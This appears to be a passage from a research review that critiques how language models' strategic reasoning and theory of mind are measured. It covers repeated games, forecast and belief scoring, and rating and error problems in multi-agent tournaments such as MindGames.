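Sohail and colleagues also tested a prompt from an earlier study, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), in which language models played ten-round games. One game was a version of Bach or Stravinsky with football and ballet as the options. A player gets 10 points if both choose its favourite, 7 if both choose the other's favourite, and 0 if they choose differently. One of GPT-4's partners was a script that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, which earns 50 points, while following the alternation would have earned 85.

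Nevertheless, when Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the script's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards as a player and from round 3 as an observer. Riemer and colleagues describe this gap between predicting a co-player and acting on the prediction. Having GPT-4 only observe also separates prediction from the pursuit of points, which *Mentalizing in an economic games context is associated with enhanced activation* (2023) identifies as a difficulty when people play economic games themselves.

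Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call *social chain-of-thought*. This improved GPT-4's coordination. In games with people, the prompt led to more coordination and cooperation, and more people thought their partner was human.

### Language models as employees

In Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, 67 people and 399 runs of language models played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was an algorithm that used influence play, with settings fitted to people's choices in an earlier experiment. Sohail and colleagues call influence play level 2, which is order 1 in the k-ToM numbering. They ran GPT-5 only with the ordinary prompt because it already reasons before answering.

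| Player | Points per round | Rounds worked | Rounds with a switch | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 34% | 46% | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 34% | 53% | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 5% | 4% | Reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 27.8 | 47% | 70% | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 1% | 0.4% | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 25.1 | 40% | 39% | Fictitious play |
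| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | Not given | Not given | None beat a fixed rate of working |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 22.4 | 23% | 22% | Influence play |

Prompting the models to predict the opponent's choice before making their own raised scores by 7 to 9 points per round. Sohail and colleagues conclude that the prompt improves performance by encouraging the models to reason about the opponent. But an employee that flips a coin averages 25 points against any employer, and with the prompt DeepSeek only reached that level and Gemini stayed below it. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were significantly worse than chance, although its score rose by 8 points.

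A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that the prompt stopped the models from repeating the same choice. Without it, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked almost every time, which an employer that tracks their choices can easily punish. Among the eight groups, those that switched more often earned more. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, so its results are the best evidence that the prompt improved reasoning about the opponent.

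The result for people is also weaker than the label "influence play" suggests. Sohail and colleagues compared the learning models with one that assumes each player works at a fixed rate, whatever happens. This model and influence play both gave people's choices a typical probability of about 54%, with influence play ahead by roughly a third of a percentage point. For GPT-5 the gap was larger, at about 57% against 53%.

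Working at a fixed random rate might even explain the winnings. According to the formula for q, the employer is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when it expects the employee to work 20% of the time. (Sohail and colleagues give the employee's equilibrium as 50%, which doesn't fit this formula.) An employee who works more often than that gives the employer a reason not to inspect, and can then profit by shirking in the remaining rounds. People and GPT-5 both worked in about a third of rounds. If the employer left about 64% of rounds uninspected, an employee that worked in a random third would earn as much as people did. But Hsieh and colleagues found that people with a higher κ earned more, which suggests that timing matters too. A program that works at random a third of the time would be a useful control.

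Some of the winning models also failed when Sohail and colleagues let them play on their own. The reinforcement learner fitted to DeepSeek worked in 66% of rounds, whereas DeepSeek had worked in 1%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 59% and 5%. A fitted model can use the long run of shirking before each choice when it predicts a recorded match, but it has to produce that run itself when it plays alone. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 may have preferred to shirk, without learning from rewards.

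Influence play described people's behavior much better, reproducing how often they worked and switched and how much they earned. It also reproduced GPT-5's work rate and earnings, but switched in only 43% of rounds, compared with GPT-5's 53%. This gap matters because Hsieh and colleagues treat alternation as a marker of influence play.

### Rock, Paper, Scissors against three levels

For the second game, Sohail and colleagues used bots at levels 0, 1 and 2 of CHASE. A win was worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. People played 40 rounds against each bot, while each run of a language model played 40 rounds against only one. GPT-5 outscored people at every level and was the only player to improve as the bots' level rose:

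| Player | Change in points per round for each extra level | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.032 | CHASE |
| GPT-5 | +0.057 | ToMk |
| DeepSeek | −0.233 | CHASE |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | −0.116 | Fictitious play |

GPT-5 gains about 2.3 points over 40 rounds for each extra level. ToMk resembles CHASE but replaces Bayes' rule with a simpler rule that raises its confidence in a level after a correct prediction.

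The best-fitting model is a poor guide to skill here. CHASE fitted both people and DeepSeek best, although DeepSeek scored lower. When DeepSeek was prompted to predict its opponent's move first, a simpler model fitted its choices best, the opposite of what the prompt was supposed to achieve. With the prompt, DeepSeek's scores fell less steeply against bots that reasoned more deeply, but its overall score didn't change significantly.

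Sohail and colleagues next used CHASE to estimate what level each player attributed to its opponent. They included GPT-5 because CHASE fitted its moves as closely as ToMk did before the penalty for CHASE's extra settings. By this measure, GPT-5 responded at the right level to all three bots, while people and DeepSeek did so clearly only against level 0. But the analysis left out the 45% of rounds in which CHASE gave no level a probability above one half, so the remaining rounds may not represent the whole match. Players who matched the bot's level more often also did not score significantly higher in any group. If matching the level earned the points, the link should have been clearer, although it would be hard to detect among nearly identical runs of GPT-5.

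The level-2 bot also has a weakness as a test of recursive reasoning. In Buergi and colleagues' equations, its moves depend only on its own past moves. If its favourite is Rock, it expects the player to choose Paper, so it plays Scissors. Scissors then becomes its favourite, so it expects Rock and plays Paper, and after that it returns to Rock. Apart from random deviations, it repeats this cycle whatever the player does. An agent that noticed the cycle could beat the bot without considering what the bot expects, but CHASE would still classify the agent's moves as level-3 reasoning.

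None of the six candidate models learns sequences like this one. Yet the programs that Wang and colleagues selected for GPT-5.1 track recent patterns without modelling the opponent's expectations. GPT-5's prompt also listed the previous ten rounds, enough to show the cycle three times. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that people didn't receive such a list. People also had only three seconds per move, while GPT-5 had no time limit. To test whether GPT-5 was tracking patterns, a researcher could add a model that learns which move usually follows the bot's last one and see whether it fits GPT-5 better than ToMk does.

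The human benchmark also depends on who plays. Sohail and colleagues recruited people online for a two-hour study, and by CHASE's estimate, 80 of the 184 (43%) could respond correctly to a level-2 opponent. In Buergi and colleagues' laboratory, where points were worth money, the figure was 79%. GPT-5's lead over the laboratory group might have been smaller.

### What the runs represent

To fit the models to Rock, Paper, Scissors, Sohail and colleagues joined three separate runs, one against each bot, into a single "participant". This probably didn't affect which model fitted best, because the models start afresh with each opponent and combining the runs differently didn't significantly change the estimated settings. But it makes the comparison with people less fair, because people had to notice that their expectations about one opponent no longer applied to the next, while each run of GPT-5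 faced only one bot.

The 2,099 runs also aren't comparable to 2,099 people, because they come from four language models, and in the inspection game the estimated variation between runs of the same model with the same prompt was close to zero. Extra runs give a more precise average for that model and prompt, but little evidence of how the results would change with another model or a differently worded prompt.

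Sohail and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2025. They used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a DeepSeek model identified only as "deepseek-chat". Of the newer models described earlier, GPT-5.1 did well in Wang and colleagues' study, and GPT-5.4 did less well in Xie and colleagues'. Those experiments used different opponents and measures, so they don't show whether GPT-5's successors would keep its advantage against deeper bots.

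## Scoring predictions and beliefs separately from winnings

CHASE and influence play estimate a player's beliefs from its moves. A more direct method is to ask the player for a forecast and compare it with the truth. This works well with k-ToM opponents, because they calculate one probability for their own next move and another for the player's. Xie and colleagues used both probabilities, alongside the usual points, to test language models at hide-and-seek.

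### From history to payoff

They divide each round into a chain of steps:

history → forecast → best response → action → payoff

The history contains both players' moves and the points from every completed round. The forecast q̂ is the agent's estimate of the probability that the opponent will choose 1. A seeker's best response is 1 if q̂ is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below. A hider's best response is the reverse. The agent then acts, the opponent's move determines the payoff, and the round is added to the history.

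An agent can fail by misjudging the opponent, or by forecasting well and then working out the wrong reply. It can also score well without forecasting at all, like the alternating seeker that beats win-stay/lose-shift. Even when an agent does forecast, its winnings are a poor measure of forecast quality, because in a two-action game every forecast on the same side of 1/2 leads to the same move.

### Errors, regret and baselines

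To score the forecast itself, a tester can use the *mean squared error*. If qₜ is the opponent's true probability of choosing 1 in round t, the error over N forecasts is

MSE = (1/N) Σ (q̂ₜ − qₜ)²

The same formula works for beliefs. Let b be the probability the opponent assigns to the agent choosing 1. The tester asks the agent to estimate b and compares the estimate with the program's value.

Against a person or another language model, q is unknown and the tester sees only the move. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, replaces qₜ with yₜ, which is 1 if the opponent chose 1 and 0 otherwise:

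Brier = (1/N) Σ (q̂ₜ − yₜ)²

On average, the Brier score equals (q̂ − q)² + q(1 − q), where q̂ is the forecast probability of an opponent's move and q is its true probability. Better forecasting can reduce only the first term, so even a perfect forecaster scores above zero if the opponent's moves are partly random.

*Expected regret* scores the action. It is the expected payoff of the best action minus that of the chosen action, both calculated from q. Riemer and colleagues calculated regret from the points the agent actually earned, so luck in the round affected their measure but doesn't affect this one. With stakes of one point, the best action has an expected regret of 0 and the other action has one of 2|2q − 1|.

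For a seeker facing a hider with q = 0.7, the measures give:

| Forecast | Move | Squared error | Expected Brier score | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.0225 | 0.2325 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.2725 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2725 | 0.8 |

The forecasts of 0.95 and 0.45 are equally inaccurate, but only 0.45 makes the seeker lose points. A tester therefore needs to measure both error and regret.

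Errors also need a baseline. The simplest is to forecast 0.5 every time, which always has a Brier score of 0.25. Its squared error is the average of (q − 0.5)², so it is hard to beat when the opponent's probabilities stay near 1/2. Another baseline is a tally of past moves plus one imaginary round of each kind, as in the hand calculation for k-ToM. The opponent's past choices are tallied to predict its move, and the agent's own past choices are tallied to predict the opponent's belief, since the opponent has been watching them.

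### Winning and losing in live play

Each live test by Xie and colleagues consisted of 20 matches of 50 rounds. The main opponents were a biased coin, a Q-learning program, win-stay/lose-shift, and k-ToM programs of orders 0, 1 and 2. The model that did so well against win-stay/lose-shift was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, after 600 updates of reinforcement learning. Its average points per match included these:

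| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay/lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Biased coin | +8.5 | +8.9 |
| Q-learning | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| k-ToM, order 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| k-ToM, order 1 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| k-ToM, order 2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

Luck alone can move an average over 20 matches by about 3 points, so none of the k-ToM scores clearly differs from zero, the average score for a player who chooses by coin flip. More training didn't change this. Between 100 and 600 updates, the seeker's score against win-stay/lose-shift rose from 29.6 to 38.3, while its score against the order-2 opponent stayed within 2 points of zero. However, the training rewarded prediction rather than winnings. The model could earn 1.95 of the 2 possible reward points per answer only by correctly predicting the opponent's next move. It learned to predict win-stay/lose-shift, which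 follows a simple rule, much better than the k-ToM opponents, which were modelling it.

The k-ToM opponents were partly predictable. In one set of 60 recorded matches against orders 0, 1 and 2, always guessing 1/2 gave a mean squared error of 0.0587, so the opponent's probability was typically about 0.24 away from 1/2. A player that knew the probability in every round could therefore earn up to about 24 points in 50 rounds.

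Model size didn't help much either. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider against the order-2 opponent, worse than the 3-billion version. But in one set of matches against win-stay/lose-shift, it scored 48 every time, with 49 wins and one loss, which simple alternation could also produce.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of the best reply to the opponent's actual next move. Against the order-2 opponent, its average score as seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3, and its average as hider improved from −14.4 to −1.2. Both final scores are near the coin-flip score, so the training may only have made the model harder to predict. Against GPT-5.4, the trained model still lost 14.7 points per match as hider.

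They also asked models to state the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. This prompt resembles the prediction prompt that raised scores in the inspection game. Here it raised GPT-5.4's score against the order-2 opponent by 9.0 points as hider, but by only 1.7 as seeker, which could be luck. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored lower against win-stay/lose-shift, by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider. Describing the opponent first seems to have disrupted an approach that was working, although the two sets of matches also differed in other ways.

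Untrained Qwen2.5-7B always played the move it had named as best in its written answers, but as seeker it often named the wrong reply to its own prediction. It named the right reply in 959 of 1,000 rounds as hider and in only 394 as seeker. In both roles, it usually named the opposite of the move it predicted, which is correct for a hider but wrong for a seeker. Its good record as hider may therefore not mean that it understood the role.

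### Forecasting from recorded matches

To compare forecasts on equal evidence, Xie and colleagues used recorded matches, mostly of ten rounds, and asked for a prediction at each point.

Training on best replies improved Qwen2.5-7B's play but did not make its forecasts accurate. Its forecast error on six recorded matches fell from 0.168 to 0.131, but the constant guess had an error of only 0.052. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the forecast was the model's relative confidence in answering "0" or "1", not a probability it had worked out and stated. Squared error heavily penalizes a model that is nearly certain of each answer, even if it is right fairly often.

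Training on the probabilities themselves worked better, as long as the prompt described the opponent. Xie and colleagues gave the model the history and the opponent's order and settings, and trained it to state q. Its error on 60 new matches fell from 0.081 to 0.010, while the constant guess had an error of 0.059. On a later set of matches, removing the description raised the model's error from 0.012 to 0.052.

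The unfamiliar prompt could explain part of this loss, since every training example had included a description. Xie and colleagues therefore gave two copies of the model the same further training, but left the description out of half of one copy's examples. When tested without a description, that copy had an error of 0.034, compared with 0.049 for the other. It improved against orders 1 and 2 but got worse against order 0, and its advantage over the constant guess against order 2 was inconclusive. Practice without the description helped, but did not give the model a general ability to identify its opponent.

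A model can also reason consistently from a bad forecast. Xie and colleagues rewarded one version of Qwen2.5-7B for accurate probabilities, and its answers followed from one another more than 99% of the time. But its forecast error was 0.117, higher than the constant guess's 0.078, and its forecasts tended to move in the wrong direction.

GPT-5.4 is a better test of what larger models can do. It could carry out the k-ToM program's calculation when given the exact rules. It updated the opponent's internal numbers round by round and came within 0.001 of the correct action probability at 52 of 54 points.

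GPT-5.4 did much worse without the rules or the opponent's identity. Xie and colleagues tested it on 24 recorded matches, collecting 216 forecasts after the opening rounds. Its forecast error was 0.064 when it stated only the opponent's next move and 0.059 when it also stated what the opponent expected it to do, a difference that could be chance. A predictor trained on other matches reached an error of 0.019 from the same histories, so the histories contained useful evidence, although this predictor had trained on the same kinds of opponent.

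GPT-5.4's reports of the opponent's belief had a squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess of 1/2. The reports were typically off by about 0.16, while the opponent's belief was typically only 0.11 from 1/2. Reports that score worse than a constant guess can still be useful. For example, if an opponent's belief alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 and a model reports 0.2 and 0.8, the model's error is 0.04, four times that of the constant guess, but its reports always identify the move the opponent expects.

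Exaggeration of this kind probably isn't the whole explanation for GPT-5.4. In a separate set of matches, Xie and colleagues gave the model its own belief reports and asked for a move, and it chose the best action in only 36 of 54 decisions. An agent that always knew which move the opponent expected should have done much better.

### Supplying the right belief, and the wrong one

To test whether the weakness lay in forming beliefs or in using them, they repeated those 54 decisions with the program's true value of b in the prompt. GPT-5.4's forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best action in 52 of the 54 decisions (96.3%), up from 66.7%. Its expected regret fell by 0.19 points per decision.

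But any number in the prompt might have focused the model's attention on the opponent, so as a control Xie and colleagues supplied beliefs from other recorded matches. With these shuffled beliefs, regret was 0.30 points higher than with the true ones, and about 0.11 higher than with the model's own reports. The model was relying on the number's value, and a wrong value misled it. Its own reports probably contained some useful information too, since regret was lower with them than with the shuffled beliefs.

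Testers need to compare true beliefs with shuffled ones because an agent can react to a belief without benefiting from its accuracy. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning changed its move in 62 of 600 decisions when the experimenters replaced true beliefs with shuffled ones, but its forecasts weren't clearly better with the true beliefs. If the experimenters had measured only whether the supplied beliefs affected its moves, they might have concluded that the model understood them.

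Xie and colleagues conclude that it is easier for GPT-5.4 to use a belief than to infer one. The results support this, but using a belief is unusually easy in their game because the best reply in both roles is whichever move the opponent expects less. If the hider expects the seeker to choose 1, it will probably hide at 0, so the seeker should choose 0. The hider should also choose 0 when the seeker expects it to choose 1, because the seeker will probably look there. A one-line program with this rule would have been right in all 54 decisions, so GPT-5.4's 52 correct decisions aren't evidence of deep reasoning about the opponent.

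The unequal stakes described earlier, where the seeker gains 3 points for a match on 1 but only 1 point for a match on 0, would prevent this shortcut. Suppose the hider thinks the seeker will choose 1 with probability 0.45. The hider considers 1 the less likely choice, but it would lose so much from a match there that it should still hide at 0. The seeker should therefore choose 0, the move the hider expects more. To choose correctly, an agent has to work out how the hider would act on its belief.

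*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) offers similar evidence from a different task. It compares 200 persuasion games played by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, with games played by 124 people. o3 did better than people when the game revealed the other side's mental states, but worse when players had to discover them through interaction.

### Limits of the hide-and-seek results

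Xie and colleagues' results all come from one game with two actions, in which different beliefs and simple habits can produce the same choice. Games with more moves can better distinguish these causes. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses four such games and makes the same comparison between using the opponent's depth of reasoning and inferring it. One condition describes that depth in words, while the other provides only a sample of the opponent's past moves. One of the games is the 11–20 game. In its usual version, each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Someone who expects 20 asks for 19, and someone who expects 19 asks for 18. A request therefore reveals much more about the player's forecast than a choice between 0 and 1 does.

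The most important test of GPT-5.4 covers only 54 decisions from six matches, one for each combination of role and opponent order. Decisions within a match aren't independent, so Xie and colleagues resampled whole matches when they calculated uncertainty, but six matches can't represent the full range of histories. Most of their experiments with trained models used a single training run, and another run might have produced different results.

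The settings also varied. GPT-5.4 played its live matches with reasoning turned off but worked on the recorded ones at medium effort, so the two sets of results together don't show that poor forecasts caused its live scores. Some comparisons between open models mixed old and new runs with different prompts. One old prompt asked a model playing the hider to predict its opponent's next "hiding action", although the opponent was the seeker.

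Asking for beliefs during a live match can also change how the agent plays, as with GPT-5.4's 9-point gain as hider. According to *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a tool called MafiaScope avoids this problem in Mafia, a game of hidden roles. After every public statement, it questions each agent on a copy of the conversation, so the answers never enter the game. It then scores the answers against the true roles and compares them with the agent's later votes. A tester could do the same in hide-and-seek by asking the copy for q and b while the original plays on.

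### Reconciling GPT-5's success with GPT-5.4's errors

These results seem to conflict with those of Sohail and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 adapted to an opponent's depth of reasoning better than people did. They also checked which level each player seemed to attribute to its opponent at the end of a 40-round match. This check included only players that CHASE classified as able to respond correctly to a level-2 opponent, which left 80 people and 174 of the 188 combined GPT-5 players. CHASE still attributed more accurate beliefs to GPT-5 than to people at every opponent level, with the largest gap at level 2. So GPT-5's advantage wasn't due only to the many people who never reached that depth.

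However, CHASE derives these beliefs from choices, whereas Xie and colleagues asked for a number and compared it with the program's own. A player can score well on the first measure but badly on the second. In the earlier example, a model that reported 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.4 and 0.6 would make the right move every time, so its choices would give CHASE no basis for a lower score. Its reports, however, would score worse than a constant guess.

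Sohail and colleagues compared GPT-5 with people, while Xie and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with a constant guess and the exact answer. Xie and colleagues did not ask people to estimate b from the same histories. People might also do worse than the constant guess, in which case a model could do better than people and still fail the test.

The opponents were probably easier to work out in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Each bot kept the same level throughout a match, and the level-2 bot tended to repeat a cycle that didn't depend on the player's moves, so a player that found a winning rule against it could keep using that rule. The rule may stop working against an order-2 k-ToM opponent, which keeps revising its estimates of how the player learns and how deeply the player reasons. GPT-5 also usually had more evidence. After the opening rounds of each match, it could always see the last ten rounds,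 whereas GPT-5.4 had one to nine rounds to base each scored forecast on in the 24 recorded matches.

Low reasoning effort can't account for GPT-5.4's poor belief reports, because it gave them at medium effort, the same setting GPT-5 used to play. Effort could matter for comparisons with GPT-5.4's live play, where reasoning was off. The limit of three seconds per move could also have affected the human scores. Buergi and colleagues found that people responded more slowly when they used higher levels of reasoning, so the limit may have hurt them most against the deepest bot.

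Both findings can be correct because they use different measures and standards. To find out whether GPT-5's success depended on accurate beliefs, a researcher could keep the Rock, Paper, Scissors bots and add a few questions. The level-1 and level-2 bots already calculate predictions of the player's moves. During each match, the researcher could use a copy of the conversation to ask GPT-5 what the bot predicts. A separate group of people could estimate the same predictions from the recorded matches, with no time limit. If GPT-5 won its matches but couldn't identify the bots' predictions, it more likely won by tracking patterns in their moves.

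## Tournaments between language models

In a tournament, other people build the co-players, so the tester loses the exact probabilities that a k-ToM opponent provides. But tournament opponents improve, while a k-ToM program's weaknesses never change. A rival team can study its defeats, find a habit in the agent that beat it, and submit a new version that exploits that habit. Dozens of teams also produce a wider range of opponents than one laboratory is likely to invent.

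Tournament results are hard to compare over time because the opponents change. An agent that wins 60% of its games in July may win 45% in October without having changed. The opponents may also be weak in ways that have nothing to do with social reasoning. If they keep breaking the rules, an agent can win without reasoning about the other players.

### What a rating measures

Agents in a tournament rarely face the same opponents equally often, so organisers convert results into ratings. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the expected score of player A against player B is

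E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. After the game, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. A lead of 50 points implies winning about 57% of the time. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, calculate that a tester would need 356 games between two agents to be sure of detecting such a lead.

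Elo ratings also depend on the order of the games. Suppose two players start at 1500, K is 32, and each beats the other once. The player who wins first rises to 1516, then loses 17.5 points in the second game because it had the higher rating. It ends at 1498.5 and its opponent at 1501.5. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once gives the two players equal ratings.

TrueSkill describes each player by an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ, which usually start at 25 and 8.3. When one new player beats another under the standard settings, the winner's estimated skill rises to about 29.2, the loser's falls to about 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to about 7.2. Expected results change the estimates less than surprising ones. TrueSkill can also handle teams and games with more than two players.

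In both systems, only the differences between ratings predict results, and those differences depend on who is in the pool. In the game Colonel Blotto, for example, two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. With 20 troops and three fields, 8-8-4 beats 7-7-6 on two fields, 7-7-6 beats 10-5-5 on two, and 10-5-5 beats 8-8-4 on two. An agent that always plays 8-8-4 would therefore rank first among 7-7-6 players and last among 10-5-5 players.

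### The MindGames arena

MindGames was a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. According to Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, 76 teams entered 944 agents in four text games:

| Game | Players | What happens | What it is meant to demand | Final-stage games with a recorded error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Each divides 20 troops among three fields, for nine rounds | Predicting hidden choices from past rounds | 8.5% |
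| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | Players talk, then cooperate or defect towards each opponent separately, for five rounds | Building trust and foreseeing betrayal | 0% |
| Codenames | 4, in two teams | One player gives one-word clues to lead a partner to the team's words on a board of 25 | Anticipating how a partner will read a clue | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Two secret mafia members kill at night, and everyone debates and votes by day | Deceiving others and detecting deception | 50.3% |

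The Prisoner's Dilemma here uses the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, but only the highest total wins, which changes what the game tests. A player has to find an ally quickly as well as judge whom to trust. Suppose one of the three players always defects. If the other two start defecting against it in the second round and keep cooperating with each other, they finish with 19 points each and the defector finishes with 18. If they wait one more round, the defector wins by 26 to 18.

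The first stage, from July to October 2025, was an open ladder on which teams could replace their agents at any time. The organisers kept some weak agents online so that nobody had to wait for a game, and teams found they could inflate their ratings by beating these repeatedly, which appears in the logs as a large share of wins against a few fixed opponents. For the second stage, the organisers froze the submissions, reset the ratings, mostly matched teams' agents with one another, and required at least 50 games of Secret Mafia and 30 of each other game. They released 29,571 games, including each player's observations and replies, of which 4,264 came from the second stage.

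Teams competed in an Efficient division, for open models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and an Unlimited one. An 8-billion-parameter model that the team In2AI had trained by reinforcement learning won the three-game track in both, ahead of prompted versions of GPT-5. Ratings can't be compared across the divisions because each has its own pool of agents. In2AI's average rating was 34.2 in the Efficient division and 38.0 in the Unlimited one, although the organisers describe the two entries as the same trained model. The difference was larger in Secret Mafia, where one agent from the team RLGaming won 73% of its Efficient games and had a rating of 27.2, while another won 75% of its Unlimited games and had a rating of 3.2.

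### Rising on other agents' errors

The organisers also counted how often each agent broke the rules and how often it was in a game where another player did. In the Efficient division of Secret Mafia, RLGaming's winning agent broke the rules in 4 of its 130 games, but at least one other player broke them in 129 of those games. The agents in second and third place had similar records, and each of the top three played only one game in which nobody broke the rules.

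Many errors did little harm, because the software silently corrected invalid actions by the doctor and the detective, two villagers with special powers. But a player who cast two invalid votes in a row was eliminated. The game starts with two mafia members and four villagers, and the mafia win once they equal the villagers in number. If they kill one villager on the first night and another is eliminated for invalid votes, they win without deceiving anyone. Games cut short by errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the normal 8 to 12. The organisers conclude that the ranking mostly reflects which agents survived while others failed.

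One agent played in most of these games. The seven ranked agents in the division filled 798 places, enough for 133 games of six players. An entry from the team Order of the Phoenix played in 132 games and made errors in 111. Keeping only the games without errors would leave each leading agent with only one game, so the useful control is to replay the tournament without that entry. This wouldn't fix the Unlimited division, where about 42% of the remaining 749 games also contained an error by the same count.

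Colonel Blotto looks much cleaner, and the organisers treat its ranking as a fair guide to strategic skill. This seems right for the top three agents, but not for team Corleone's, which came fourth. In the Efficient division, team Odyssean's agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games by giving invalid orders, apparently 71 of them against Corleone's agent. Corleone's agent won 73 of its 183 games, so it apparently won only two of the 112 that nobody forfeited. The overall error rate of 8.5% doesn't show this, so a tester has to break the wins down by opponent and by how each game ended.

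In Codenames, illegal clues by other players ended 34 of In2AI's 69 Efficient games. The organisers attribute these errors to opponents, but their data appear to count teammates as opponents. If the other team had made all 34 errors, In2AI would have won those games by forfeit and won only 5 of its 31 error-free games. If its own partner made a third of them, In2AI won about 16 of the 31, which is much more plausible for a leading agent. Logs of team games should therefore record which team made each error.

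As a general check, the organisers suggest distrusting a ranking when more than about 30% of games contain an error and the games that end early typically do so before reaching half the normal length. They chose these thresholds after seeing results from their own four games, and Corleone's record shows that a game can pass the check even when some of its ratings mean little.

### A frozen pool of opponents

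The organisers released a fixed set of opponents so that people could test new agents after the competition. It contains three agents for Colonel Blotto, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames, and four for Secret Mafia, all from the Efficient division and chosen for high ratings and few errors. A new agent plays 198 games against them: 30 of Colonel Blotto, 36 each of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames, and 96 of Secret Mafia. The schedule rotates it through the seats, partners and opponents. Only the new agent's rating changes, so two laboratories can compare results obtained months apart. Each report includes error counts and a separate win rate for each role, which matters because the mafia won more often than the villagers whichever agents were playing.

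This avoids a standard that keeps changing but brings back some weaknesses of scripted opponents. The opponents no longer adapt, and a developer can practise against them. They are also small models from 2025, so strong newcomers might win nearly every game and be impossible to rank. With only 30 games of Colonel Blotto, a win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

The pool also doesn't remove all the errors. One reference agent gave illegal clues in 17 of its 69 Codenames games. The Secret Mafia agents' ratings come from the same error-filled games that made the ranking doubtful. For Secret Mafia, the organisers advise reading the error counts before the rating and treating the rating only as a comparison with these particular opponents.

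### Moves that no agent chose

The software replaced every invalid choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma games with cooperation, so the games had no recorded errors and an agent that failed to answer looked trusting. One of RLGaming's agents won only 5 of its 257 games. The team had noticed a tendency to defect constantly, which two cooperating rivals can punish, but malformed replies recorded as cooperation could also explain the losses. The logs contain the original replies, so someone could check whether the agent's replies were malformed.

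When Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited their own study of 1,855 games between seven language models, they found that such substitutions had damaged the results. The games included a bluffing game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an auction. Each reply could use at most 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Models that reason before answering often used all of these on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software filled in a fixed move. In the bluffing game, the software filled in 99.5% of the moves for Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 86% for GPT-5-mini.

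In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the substitute move was defection, and it accounted for 78% of Kimi K2's choices. The first version of the study, released in March 2026, had credited the model with "strategic defection timing". In the auction, the substitute was the bid that game theory recommends, so a model that gave no answer appeared to bid perfectly.

These empty replies also distorted the ratings of models that had answered properly. Wins over opponents that gave empty replies raised their ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points, while the automatic defections lowered their ratings in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 116 to 144. The first version had reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill at bluffing and skill at judging a partner's confidence. After the corrections, only four models had enough valid moves in both games, which was too few to test the correlation, so Pechon-Elkins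 and Chun withdrew the claim.

The warning sign in the logs is an ordinary move recorded beside an empty or unfinished reply, often the same move many times. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now count a move only if they can recover it from the model's original text. They also recalculate the ratings without games against opponents that mostly failed to answer, because if they deleted only the bad moves, the undeserved wins would still count.

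The wording of the rules can also affect the results. When the prompt told a story about claims and bluffs, GPT-4o-mini bluffed in about 8% of the rounds where it had a reason to, compared with 65% to 67% when the prompt described the same payoffs more drily. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time with every wording. A tournament that uses only one prompt could therefore produce a ranking that another prompt would reverse. The first version of the study reported no bluffing under the drier prompts because the analysis tried to read the moves from a missing field and recorded the result as zero.

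### Losing the way, or failing to spot the liar

An agent can follow every rule and still lose for reasons that aren't social. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a grid world based on the video game *Among Us*. Crewmates walk between rooms completing tasks, while impostors sabotage the tasks and kill crewmates. From time to time, all players vote on whom to expel. They can't talk to one another, so they have to judge by what they have seen.

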